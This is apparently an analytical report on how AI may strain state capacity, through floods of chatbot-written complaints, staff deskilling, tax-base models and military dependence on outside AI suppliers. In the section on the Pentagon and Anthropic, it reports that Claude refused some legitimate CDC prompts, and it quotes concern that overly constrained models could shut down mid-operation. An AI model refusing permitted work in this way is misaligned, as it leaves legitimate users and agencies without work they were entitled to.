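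The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264. The Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes the rise partly to chatbots recommending the office to people who had never heard of it. The chatbots often recommended it wrongly, and complaints outside its remit rose by 62%, to 2,249. Complaints within its remit also rose, from 875 to 1,241. Complaints to the EU's data protection supervisor rose even more steeply, from 555 to 2,725, and it rejected most of them as inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026).

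British evidence is vaguer. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen complaints bodies, including the Housing Ombudsman, which deals with social housing in England. Complaints fluctuated a lot but rose overall. Rosenbaum suspects that AI contributed but calls the evidence "circumstantial and anecdotal", and none of the bodies seems to have formally analysed how much of the rise was due to AI. At least one jump came after the Pensions Ombudsman restored its online form, which had been unavailable for part of 2023.

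US federal agencies received about 1.5 million requests for government records in the 2024 fiscal year, up from about 1.2 million the year before. More than half went to the Department of Homeland Security, mostly from people who wanted immigration files, so changes in immigration probably contributed at least as much to the increase as chatbots did. Rosenbaum cites a more direct measurement of AI use, a study that found signs of AI-generated text in 18% of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It is still unclear how many of those people would have complained without AI.

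### How a small shortfall becomes a long wait

An office can absorb extra requests for a while without anyone outside noticing, and then fall behind quickly. Suppose an invented office can handle 1,050 requests a month and usually receives 1,000. If requests rise to 1,200, it falls behind by 150 a month, or 1,800 a year. If each request also takes 25% longer, the office can handle only 840 a month (1,050 ÷ 1.25) and falls behind by 360 a month, or 4,320 a year.

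| | Requests a month | Capacity a month | Arrears after a year | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 1,000 | 1,050 | None | Under a month |
| More requests | 1,200 | 1,050 | 1,800 | 1.7 months |
| More and harder requests | 1,200 | 840 | 4,320 | 5.1 months |

Requests have risen by only a fifth, but their extra length more than doubles the backlog and triples the wait. If requests were still the old length, an eighth fewer would be enough to stop the backlog from growing. At the new length, it would take 30% fewer requests, or 30% less time spent on each, and neither would reduce the existing backlog.

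If requests only become more numerous, the office is as capable as before. It may never have been able to serve everyone legally entitled to help, with a difficult procedure hiding the shortfall. State capacity falls when requests become longer without becoming more informative, because the same staff get less done.

### Many of the new claims are valid

Some of the requests that overload an office come from people who are owed money. According to the groups that Sell quotes, between a quarter and a third of the objections to German job centre decisions that ended in 2025 brought at least a partial correction, as did about a third of the lawsuits. A mistake or omission by the office was the deciding factor in 51% of the successful objections. People filed about half a million objections that year, so job centres probably caused at least 60,000 of them through their own errors.

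Success rates vary by court. In Duisburg, a third of all lawsuits succeeded at least partly, but only 17% of those about the main benefit for jobseekers did. Most lawsuits that ended in 2025 began before the surge, so they are a poor guide to the merit of AI-written ones. Urgent cases are more recent, and in Hesse applicants won at least partly in 16% of those that judges decided in 2025. That figure leaves out disputes where the office gave way before a ruling.

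People also have good reasons to ask a chatbot. Germany has only about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with more than 11,000 in employment law. The Duisburg court acknowledges that applicants use AI to make up for this shortage or overcome a language barrier. The European Ombudsman opened 19% more inquiries in 2025 than in 2024, so some of the extra complaints were worth investigating.

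Chatbots can also spoil a good case. A German judges' association, NRV (2026), describes claimants who pass on chatbot text without checking it, while documents that matter to the case go unnoticed. The judge still has to read all of it. In a Dutch case described in TNO's *When AI floods government services* (2026), a municipality and a court both spent a lot of time refuting arguments based on sources that didn't exist.

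### Fees, limits, simpler rules and AI triage

Governments had responded to flooding in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small measures such as guidance on using AI. The remedies governments could try next differ in how quickly they work and who pays for them.

#### Fees

A fee is the quickest remedy. Australia has considered bringing back charges for records requests. In November 2026, Germany's state justice ministers called for measures to protect the social courts, possibly including a "protective fee", according to taz. Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) reports that Saxony's minister was considering such a fee after courts there received claims of up to 300 pages.

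Fees hurt people who can't afford to lose the money if their claim fails. In 2013, Britain began charging up to £1,200 to take an employer to a tribunal. Claims fell by roughly two-thirds, but the share that succeeded did not rise, which suggests that the fee deterred people with good cases at least as much as people with bad ones. The Supreme Court struck down the fee in 2017. A fee for urgent benefit cases would fall on people who say they have no money for rent. The state could exempt poor applicants, but they would make up a large share of the cases in a court that deals with basic benefits, and somebody would have to process the exemptions.

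#### Limits

A cap on requests per person limits someone who files hundreds, but not thousands of people who file one each, which seems to be the more common problem. A page limit reduces length but disadvantages people whose affairs are complicated. Per-person caps also require the office to know who is writing, so Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks for the most exposed services. These would shut out some people who have no digital identity, unless the office kept another way to file requests.

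British officials can already refuse a records request that is vexatious or would cost too much to answer. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* points out that nobody designed these rules for machine-written requests. The official guidance on vexatious requests tells officials to consider a request's burden, motive and value. That is probably sensible, because a request written by AI can still be worth answering.

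#### Simpler rules and better forms

In October 2025 the European Ombudsman stopped registering complaints that arrived by email. Senders now get a standard reply that explains what the office can investigate and directs them to an online form. Complaints outside its remit fell from about 67% of the total to 47% in November and December. The drop is partly because redirected emails no longer count as complaints, and a few of the people who gave up at that point may have had a valid case. The result still looks good for a change that required no new law.

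A more ambitious government could pay some benefits automatically, so that nobody had to apply for them. That takes years and usually requires legislation. The treasury would also have to spend more, because many budgets are based on the expectation that some people won't claim what they are due. If the treasury couldn't find the money, it might cut the benefit for everyone.

mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) suggests making one answer serve many people. An office that publishes its reply to a records request spares the next person from asking. This is less useful for benefits, where each claimant's circumstances differ, but complaints about the same fault could lead to one correction for everybody affected. The NRV wants guided digital filing for the social courts, which might keep the chatbot's essay out and get the missing documents in.

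#### AI triage

In 21 of the 84 cases, the government introduced AI tools, for instance to sort public comments or detect forged medical certificates. Such tools could help a great deal with long documents. In the invented office, software that cut handling time by 30% would stop the backlog from growing without the office having to turn anyone away. People with unusual cases are most likely to lose, because the software may sort their cases wrongly and a tired official may not look at them again. The office can also come to depend on its software supplier.

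#### Whether the remedies will be enough

Schmitz and colleagues expect responses like these to stop most cases of flooding, and they think a sudden collapse of services is unlikely. They base this on earlier surges because they didn't measure whether the responses in their own cases worked. The precedents are fairly encouraging. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) mentions that American officials processed 700,000 comments on a single air pollution limit, although changing the limit took three years. But in August 2026, in the middle of a surge, the president of Germany's Federal Social Court warned that urgent cases could block the courts, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026).

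More importantly, a short queue is a poor sign of capacity. If a fee clears the backlog by deterring people who are legally entitled to a benefit, the state is still failing to provide that benefit, but its figures no longer show the failure. Schmitz and colleagues predict that governments will use fees and other obstacles, because nothing else works fast enough once a surge has begun.

### Whether people lose skills when they rely on AI

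An office that uses AI to answer AI-written requests may gradually lose expertise. Caseworkers learn to judge difficult files partly by handling hundreds of easy ones, and software takes over the easy ones first.

The best-known measurement of this kind of loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, and doctors then used it for some patients but not for others. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients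 after, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That is a large drop, but the study can't show that AI caused it. The study didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres were also much busier in the second period, when they carried out 1,382 examinations, including those that used AI, and doctors miss things when they are tired. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, which is below the rate they had achieved earlier without it and suggests that something besides their skill had changed.

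Doctors who had each done thousands of examinations are also unlikely to have forgotten how in three months. They may have got used to prompts and paid less attention without them. A habit like that would probably be easier to correct than a lost skill, but the study ended too soon to tell.

There is much less evidence about officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is mildly reassuring about blind deference, but the experiments tested single decisions. An official could treat every recommendation sensibly for years and still slowly lose the ability to decide without one. To measure skill loss, an office would have to give the same caseworkers a set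 of files to decide without software, once before it introduced AI and again a year or two later. This would take a few days of work.

The loss of expertise could be smaller in benefits work than in endoscopy, because an official can look up a rule, while a doctor has seconds to notice a shape on a screen. It could also be larger, because a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear about it, while a doctor soon learns from the laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma. Where caseworkers mostly sign what software has drafted, the verification gap also grows as their skill fades.

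### Automation combined with staff cuts

The US federal government is adopting AI while cutting staff. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact, meaning the system's output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. In February 2025 the president ordered agencies to prepare large-scale staff reductions, and in April the White House told them to speed up their use of AI. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth that year.

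The count is a poor measure of how far agencies depend on these systems, because an entry might be a tool that transcribes meetings or one that screens thousands of claims a day. AI also did not cause the cuts, which the administration wanted for its own reasons. Caputo is hopeful that AI could make agencies more effective and easier for courts and the public to understand, but he objects to dismantling expertise when new risks require more of it.

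Adopting AI and cutting caseworkers are each fairly easy to undo if an office does only one of them. An office that adopts AI but keeps its caseworkers can switch the software off and be slow for a few months. If it cuts staff without adopting AI, work piles up, people complain, and the ministry can see what it has lost. When an office does both, the software does the work of the people who left, so nothing seems wrong. The savings go into next year's budget, experienced staff retire, and new recruits don't get the routine files they would have learned from. The office may discover the lost expertise only when the software fails, the law changes, or the supplier raises its price.

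The time it would take to rebuild a workforce depends on how many experienced people remain. Suppose an office once had 100 caseworkers, training takes two years, and each experienced caseworker can train two newcomers at a time. If 40 are left, the office can be back to 100 in two years. If only 10 are left, it will have 30 after two years and 90 after four, and it won't return to 100 until a third group finishes training after six. These numbers are invented, but an office probably loses far more when it lets go of its last few experts than its first few, in any work that people learn from each other.

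There is hardly any evidence that AI has caused a public office to lose expertise. The closest examples involve older software or ordinary mismanagement. In April 2020, when the pandemic put huge numbers of people out of work, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The state's benefit systems were more than forty years old, and few people could still maintain them because those who understood them had retired. The South African Revenue Service also lost people it could not easily replace, through mismanagement. Both kept working and repaired some of the damage. Neither had handed its judgement of individual cases to software, as an office would if it let AI decide claims and stopped training people to decide them.

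## Economic models of tax revenue under automation

In most rich countries, much of the money for training caseworkers comes from taxes on people's work. If AI takes over more of that work, a government could run short of money even while the economy grows, because these countries usually tax wages more heavily than profits and other income from capital.

Suppose a government takes 38% of labour income and 20% of capital income, and labour's share of all income falls from 62% to 57%:

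before: 0.38 × 62 + 0.20 × 38 = 31.2

after: 0.38 × 57 + 0.20 × 43 = 30.3

The change reduces government revenue by 0.9 percent of value added, the total income the economy produces. This equals the 18-point gap between the two tax rates multiplied by the 5 percent of income that moved.

That loss is relative to the size of the economy. If the economy also grew by 12%, from 100 to 112, revenue would still rise from 31.2 to 33.9, or about 9%. But a government that started with a balanced budget would run a deficit if its spending grew as fast as the economy.

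### The deficit equation

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, put revenue and spending into one equation for the primary deficit, which leaves out interest on government debt:

b = s_E − τ_L s_L − τ_K (1 − s_L) − τ_c (1 − s_E) − τ̃

| Term | Meaning | EU value, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| b | Primary deficit as a share of value added | |
| s_E | Spending on public services, such as schools and hospitals | 18.3% |
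| s_L | Labour's share of value added (capital gets the rest) | 51.9% |
| τ_L | Tax rate on labour income | 37.0% |
| τ_K | Tax rate on capital income | 19.6% |
| τ_c | Tax rate on private consumption | 19.6% |
| τ̃ | All other taxes, minus pensions, cash benefits and other spending | Constant |

In one model, production consists of many small tasks, and AI moves some of them from people to machines. Moving a task initially cuts its cost by 20%. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in the private sector and another 2.5% in public services. Companies can rent unlimited machines at a constant price, while the number of workers stays the same, so wages rise by 2.8%. Public services rely more on people than companies do, so they become relatively more expensive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

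The effect on the deficit depends mostly on how many services the government provides. If it provides as much as households would choose when faced with the true cost, the economy grows by 12% and the deficit rises by 0.87 points of value added. Nearly all of this, 0.79 points, comes from the shift of income towards capital, and the higher cost of services adds only 0.09. If the government instead provides the same services as before, the economy grows by 14% and the deficit falls by 1.54 points. Private consumption would then be 17% higher, while schools and hospitals would provide no more than they do now. Services could grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit, but households would want them to grow by 11.3%.

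Automating public services faster doesn't stop the deficit from rising if the government expands services to meet demand. The deficit rises by 0.83 points if AI takes over no public-service tasks, and by 0.92 points if it takes over as many as in the private sector. Automation makes services cheaper, but all the extra income goes to the owners of machines, who pay a lower tax rate, and a richer public wants more services.

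A rise of 0.87 points is significant but manageable, equal to about two-thirds of what the EU expects its ageing population to add to public spending between 2022 and 2070. The speed of the change may matter more than its size. Labour's share has fallen by 0.1 to 0.2 points a year in recent decades, and at that pace the fall in the main scenario would take 25 to 50 years. Bastani and colleagues don't predict how long it would take with AI.

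### Why countries differ, and what the results depend on

The deficit rises in all 27 EU countries if public services follow demand and falls in all of them if services stay fixed. Most of the variation between countries comes from the gap between their tax rates on labour and capital. Slovakia has a gap of 29 points and the largest rise, 1.43 points. Luxembourg and the Netherlands have gaps of about 7 points, and their deficits rise by about 0.4 points. A large public sector makes little difference. France spends more on public services than almost any other EU country, but it also taxes capital at 27%, so its deficit rises by 0.59 points.

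Some of the ranking depends on how self-employment income is classified. Greece, which has a lot of self-employed people, comes second when all their earnings are treated as capital income. When Bastani and colleagues count two-thirds of those earnings as labour income, Greece drops to 23rd.

Pensions and cash benefits matter more. They cost EU governments 17.6% of value added, and the main results assume that they grow as fast as the economy. If they rose only with wages, governments would save about 1.5 points, or about 2 points if they rose only with prices. Either saving would more than offset the 0.87 points. Pensioners would be no poorer than before, but they would fall behind everyone who owned shares.

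The model also assumes that everyone whose task goes to a machine finds other work at the going wage. If many didn't, the government would collect less tax and pay more benefits, so the estimate is probably too low in this respect. If companies couldn't get any more machines, wages would fall by 9 to 10% and output would hardly grow. The deficit would then rise by 0.47 points if services followed demand, or fall by 0.34 points if they stayed fixed.

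AI could also help workers without replacing them. If it made teachers and doctors more productive at the tasks they keep, services would get cheaper and the deficit would shrink.

### When the owners of AI are abroad

In the models so far, the people who own the machines live in the country and pay tax there. Many European governments can't count on that, since most leading AI companies are American or Chinese. Foreign ownership is the closest these models come to an outside power weakening the state, although the owners may intend no harm and only want to be paid.

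Bastani and colleagues consider a case in which foreign investors finance all of the capital that automation adds, so EU residents own about 80% of the total.

| Who owns the new capital | Change in deficit if services follow demand | Change if services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Foreigners, taxed where they live | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners, taxed where the capital operates | +0.8 | +0.2 |

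In the worst case, freezing services no longer helps, because residents hardly demand more of them. The income from the new machines leaves the country, so the government can tax neither that income nor what the owners buy with it, and residents gain only through wages. The 2.9 points may be an overestimate, because the calculation has benefits rising as fast as output, which in this case grows much faster than residents' incomes. In the last row, a government that can tax capital where it operates avoids most of the damage.

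*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes a harder version of this problem, in which the foreign company owns an AI model that others can't easily copy and charges well above cost for it. The licence fees come to about 13% of the country's output. Local firms deduct these fees as a business expense, so corporate tax raises almost nothing from them. The foreign company uses the money to buy shares in local companies and eventually holds about 70% of the country's capital.

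The simulation compares several ways of taxing this economy:

| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because robots stay where they work, but it raises little because most of the lasting profit comes from the AI model. The 30% tax is more of a thought experiment, since tax treaties usually cap such rates at about 15% or less.

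These numbers are much less certain than the ranking. The 13% follows from an assumed profit margin. The 70% assumes that the owner can spend its fees only on local assets. If it took them all as imported goods instead, its share would fall to zero, though local output would also be about 30% lower. Competition from free models could also remove the problem. If they became good enough to drive prices down to cost, there would be no excess profit to send abroad, but also none to tax.

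### What governments could tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, consider economies in which labour's share keeps falling towards zero. They calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when labour gets 60% of income, but only 18% when labour gets 20%. The United States currently raises about 25% of GDP from all its taxes, so in the second case no tax on wages could pay for its current government.

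Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes as long as people do most of the consuming. A steady tax on spending applies to everyone's purchasing power, including that of people who live off their wealth, without discouraging saving. To replace every American tax, the rate would have to be about 37.5%. At rates like that, evasion becomes more tempting and people do more for themselves at home. Poorer people also spend a larger share of their income, so Korinek and Lockwood combine the tax with an equal payment to everyone. Foreign owners who spend their profits elsewhere would still escape the tax.

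Taxes on capital, including robots and computer chips, discourage the investment that makes the economy grow. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore mostly save them for a later stage, when AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn, leaving people's spending too small a tax base. In their simplest model of that stage, the best rate is about 4% of the capital each year. They make an exception for rents, which are returns above what investors needed to justify investing. A government can tax rents heavily without deterring investment, if it can identify them. But it is hard to tell afterwards whether a huge profit was a rent or a fair reward for a risky bet. According to the Brookings page for *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek holds an unpaid seat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which would pay some of these taxes. Anthropic had no input into the paper.

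Several American business figures, including the investor Mark Cuban, have proposed taxing the use of AI, in some cases by the token, a fragment of text that AI companies use as their unit of usage. The commentator Dave Friedman objects that each company defines its own tokens and could redefine them to pay less. The price of a token has also fallen roughly 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge would soon be either crushing or trivial. *Position* avoids most of these problems by proposing a tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill and collected by the customer's own country, which makes it close to an ordinary sales tax. It would also exempt business customers, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, so a company that replaced its payroll clerks with AI would pay no extra tax for doing so.

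Friedman also warns that taxing American AI providers would push customers towards foreign ones. This objection is serious in the United States but weaker in a country that imports its AI, because that country can tax what every provider sells there, wherever the servers are.

Governments could also tax the electricity that data centres use, which utilities already meter. Virginia's lawmakers have approved such a tax, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). But it is hard to tell how much of the electricity goes to AI, and companies can build their next data centre in another state. The revenue also goes to the place that hosts the data centre, which may be far from the workers who lost their jobs to automation.

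The remaining option is for the public to own part of the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-off, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed a fund of his own. Korinek and Lockwood like public funds as insurance, because they pay out most if AI companies become enormously profitable, and nobody has to predict whether that will happen. But a government that relies on dividends needs its taxpayers less, as in a rentier state, and may be reluctant to regulate companies it partly owns. A country without big AI companies would also have to buy shares in foreign ones at the market price.

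### Whether the state can still assess and collect

A state loses fiscal capacity when it gets worse at collecting taxes, as happened at the South African Revenue Service, where collection deteriorated although the economy still had plenty to tax. A shrinking tax base is not in itself a loss of fiscal capacity, since the tax office may still work perfectly.

The models deal almost entirely with how automation changes the tax base, not with governments' ability to collect. Bastani and colleagues calculate their tax rates from what governments actually collected in 2023, so the rates already include that year's evasion and avoidance. They hold those rates constant, which assumes that tax offices will collect just as effectively after automation. In their main scenario, capital ends up with almost 53% of income. If better avoidance cut the rate actually collected on capital income from 19.6%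 to 17.6%, governments would lose just over one percentage point of value added, more than the 0.87-point rise in the deficit in that scenario.

Tax offices may fail to collect some of the tax they are owed as automation moves income away from wages, the kind of income they can check most easily. Wages are easy to tax because employers deduct the tax from them. For 2014 to 2016, the US Internal Revenue Service estimated that people left about 1% of such wages off their returns, but 55% of the income that nobody else reported. Company profits are more visible than cash from odd jobs, but checking them takes scarce specialists, and big companies employ their own.

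AI companies can avoid tax especially easily because their most valuable assets are software and brands, which they can assign to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. In the simulation, a government that taxes AI revenue, licence fees and robots together raises 7.6% of output if the foreign owner moves nothing to another country, but only 5.3% if the owner is good at booking its income elsewhere. The tax on AI revenue doesn't depend on where the servers are, so the government would need accountants who can challenge where a company records its sales.

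A token tax would be hard to check because only the AI company sees everything its model generates. Researchers have shown that companies could inflate the token count to overcharge customers, and a tax would give them a reason to understate it to the government. *Position* suggests that the cloud companies that run the models should audit the counts, falling back on average usage and then on a full inspection if the first check fails. But some AI companies own their cloud and would be auditing themselves, and people who run a free model on their own computers would have no bill to tax.

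Much less is known about ordinary taxpayers who use AI to cheat. A business that pays value-added tax can deduct the tax on its purchases, so at a 20% rate, a fake invoice for €10,000 before tax can cut its tax bill by €2,000. AI can produce the invoice, a matching delivery note and a plausible email exchange in minutes, while an inspector may have to track down the supposed supplier. Nobody can say how much revenue is lost this way, because official estimates of unpaid tax usually appear years late and don't separate AI-assisted fraud from other fraud.

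In the cases visible so far, AI has wasted time. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a British taxpayer appealing a penalty cited nine rulings that AI had invented. The tribunal noticed, and she lost. Hammond predicts that AI accountants will make tax returns too convoluted to audit, but this has yet to be seen, and tax offices can also use AI to look for fraud.

### New tax rates or lost capacity

On this evidence, the models show that governments would need to change tax rates or spending, but not that they would lose capacity. The change could be quite small. In the EU scenario with domestic owners, either raising the capital tax rate from 19.6% to about 21.3% or adding about 1.1 percentage points to the consumption tax rate would close the gap, if nobody changed their behaviour in response. Governments have made much bigger adjustments before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek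 and Lee Lockwood*, points out that the modern income tax and value-added tax were responses to major shifts in the economy, though sometimes late ones.

Taxing AI is harder when its owners are foreign, mainly for political reasons. The taxes that work best on imported AI closely resemble the digital services taxes that several countries already charge big technology companies. The United States treats those taxes as discrimination against its firms. Between 2019 and 2021, it investigated six countries' digital taxes and prepared tariffs of 25%, which it then suspended. It renewed the threat in 2025. By the middle of 2026, Canada had repealed its tax, India had dropped a similar one and Italy had agreed to reform its own.

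All three countries had tax offices that could run such a tax, but they gave in because the threatened tariffs would have cost them more than the tax was worth. The threat therefore limited which policies they could choose. This resembles the coercion Lee described, except that the state gives up a source of income instead of control over land.

Domestic politics can have the same effect. Faivre and Cen list political capture among the dangers of AI taxation, and a company that earns a tenth of a country's output could spend heavily on lobbying. An EU-wide tax needs the consent of all 27 governments, so any one of them can block it. Each government can still tax on its own, but it would then have less support against any American tariffs.

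Blocking a tax reduces state capacity if the resulting shortfall lasts and the government covers it by cutting administration. Tax offices are a tempting place to cut because voters rarely notice the loss of auditors, as the long decline in American audits suggests. The government would then have fewer people able to value an AI company's licence or challenge where it books its sales. If the political obstacle later disappeared, parliament could pass the new tax within a few months, but training enough specialists to collect it would take years.

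## Case reports on police and armed forces that rely on outside AI

A state could in principle keep its police and army but lose control of what makes them effective, if a company supplies an important part and can withhold it. An army that loses its communications or targeting software can lose a battle the same day, even if it still has all its soldiers, whereas a shortage of tax specialists costs a government money over several years.

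Nobody has documented a state losing control of its territory because its police or armed forces relied on outside AI. The evidence is a handful of disputes between governments and their suppliers, and much of it comes from unnamed officials or people with a stake in the outcome. The cases give some idea of who could withhold what, how long the state needed to find a substitute, and who prevailed.

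### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the clearest example of a company restricting something an army needed in battle, although it is not an AI system. Ukrainian units use it to talk to each other, watch drone video and aim artillery.

In September 2022 Ukraine wanted Starlink coverage near Crimea for an attack by naval drones on the Russian fleet, and Musk refused to switch it on. In July 2025 Reuters reported that later in September 2022 he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of the Kherson and Donetsk regions during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Reuters said at least 100 terminals went dead, drones lost contact, and Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. It cited three unnamed people for the order, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, Musk prevailed for some weeks,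 though Ukraine still retook Beryslav in November.

Ukraine could not compel an American company to do anything, and it had no comparable alternative to Starlink. Even in April 2025, Starlink's competitor Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink. Ukraine's allies could pay for the service, and in June 2023 the US defence department confirmed that it was doing so. An arrangement that had relied heavily on goodwill was now under contract, but the contract also gave Washington influence over the service. Reuters reported in February 2025 that, during talks about Ukraine's minerals, American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off the country's access to Starlink, which Musk denied.

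Ukraine's dependence on SpaceX has sometimes worked in its favour. In February 2026 the company agreed to serve only registered Starlink terminals in Ukraine, which cut off many Russian units that had been using smuggled ones.

### The dispute over Claude

The United States had far more power over its supplier, Anthropic, when the two fell out in 2026. Until then, Anthropic's model Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the defence department's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Claude mostly summarised information and had no direct connection to weapons, but it was also part of Maven, a system built by the data company Palantir that suggests and ranks targets. Capital Brief reports that the military kept using Claude in its campaign in Iran after the government had banned the model.

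The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the defence department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed. On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the defence department six months to do so.

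#### What Anthropic could withhold

Anthropic had less power to withhold Claude than the public argument suggested. The department first said that the company might alter Claude or shut it off mid-operation, but the court found that Anthropic could do neither. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic cannot read what soldiers type into it. The two restrictions were contract terms that the company had no technical way to enforce. The department later narrowed its claim, saying that Anthropic might build sabotage into a future version.

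Anthropic could still have refused to supply newer versions, and an old model soon falls well behind. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold access or set conditions on it is an operational risk, even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

A model can also refuse work without anyone at the company deciding that it should. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic helped resolve the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. A refusal like that would matter more in a war. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation of Anthropic, and its majority cited the "deeply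 sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

#### How long the replacement took

OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the ban, but replacing Claude took about seven months. In mid-March the department's AI chief said it would be more than a month before the military could start moving off the Anthropic tools it was using in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that Maven's share had moved months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October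 the BBC learned that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

Installing a different model is quick, but security reviews and everything people have built around the old model delay the switch. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about the first weeks after a switch from Claude, when staff would still be checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones.

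Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Michael thought Maven's users preferred the new models, and that Palantir's technology chief said the switch had not hampered operations. They may be right, but Michael was defending his own decision and Palantir sells the system. An independent comparison of Maven's results before and after the switch would be much better evidence, but none is public.

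#### Who prevailed

Anthropic kept its two limits on the use of Claude, and the department dropped it as a supplier without carrying out the threat to compel the company. It is unclear whether the department escaped such limits altogether, since OpenAI added restrictions on surveillance to its own deal after a public backlash.

The courts have so far disagreed. In August the California court struck down the first designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, though it said the department was free to choose its AI vendor. The Washington court, ruling under a different law, found that Hegseth had acted within his powers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

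The state's capacity held up fairly well. It had relied on a single model, which Michael called a mistake. Within a year it had several, because rival American companies had models of similar quality and wanted the business. A government that bought its AI abroad could also have changed supplier, but it could not have threatened foreign companies with a law like the Defense Production Act.

Using that power too freely may drive away good suppliers, which would weaken the army. Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that the Washington ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", because the government could punish any company that fell out of favour (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). In the spring, there was little sign of suppliers staying away. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small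 AI rivals*, found small defence start-ups suddenly taking calls from generals and investors.

Other suppliers can cut off a customer's access. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft could do this because the services ran on its own computers. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the newspaper's first report. Microsoft was able to limit how its own product was used, but the army apparently carried on with another one.

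### Palantir and the software underneath

Maven could change models because Claude ran on top of software that stayed in place. Much of that software is Palantir's, and it connects the military's many data sources to officers' screens. Replacing Palantir's software would therefore take much more work than replacing Claude. Nobody has tried this with Maven, so the best evidence comes from police forces.

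In 2017, the New York Police Department tried to stop using Palantir's software. BuzzFeed News reported that the department had started work on its own system, built with IBM products, in the summer of 2016 and planned to drop Palantir by the following July. One of the largest and richest police forces in the world had thus allowed about a year for the switch. The department had its own raw data, such as arrest records and number plates, but it also wanted the analysis that officers had produced with Palantir's software, in a form the new system could read. Palantir said that handing this over would expose its intellectual property. The department was free to leave, but it risked losing years of detective work. The public record doesn't show how the dispute ended.

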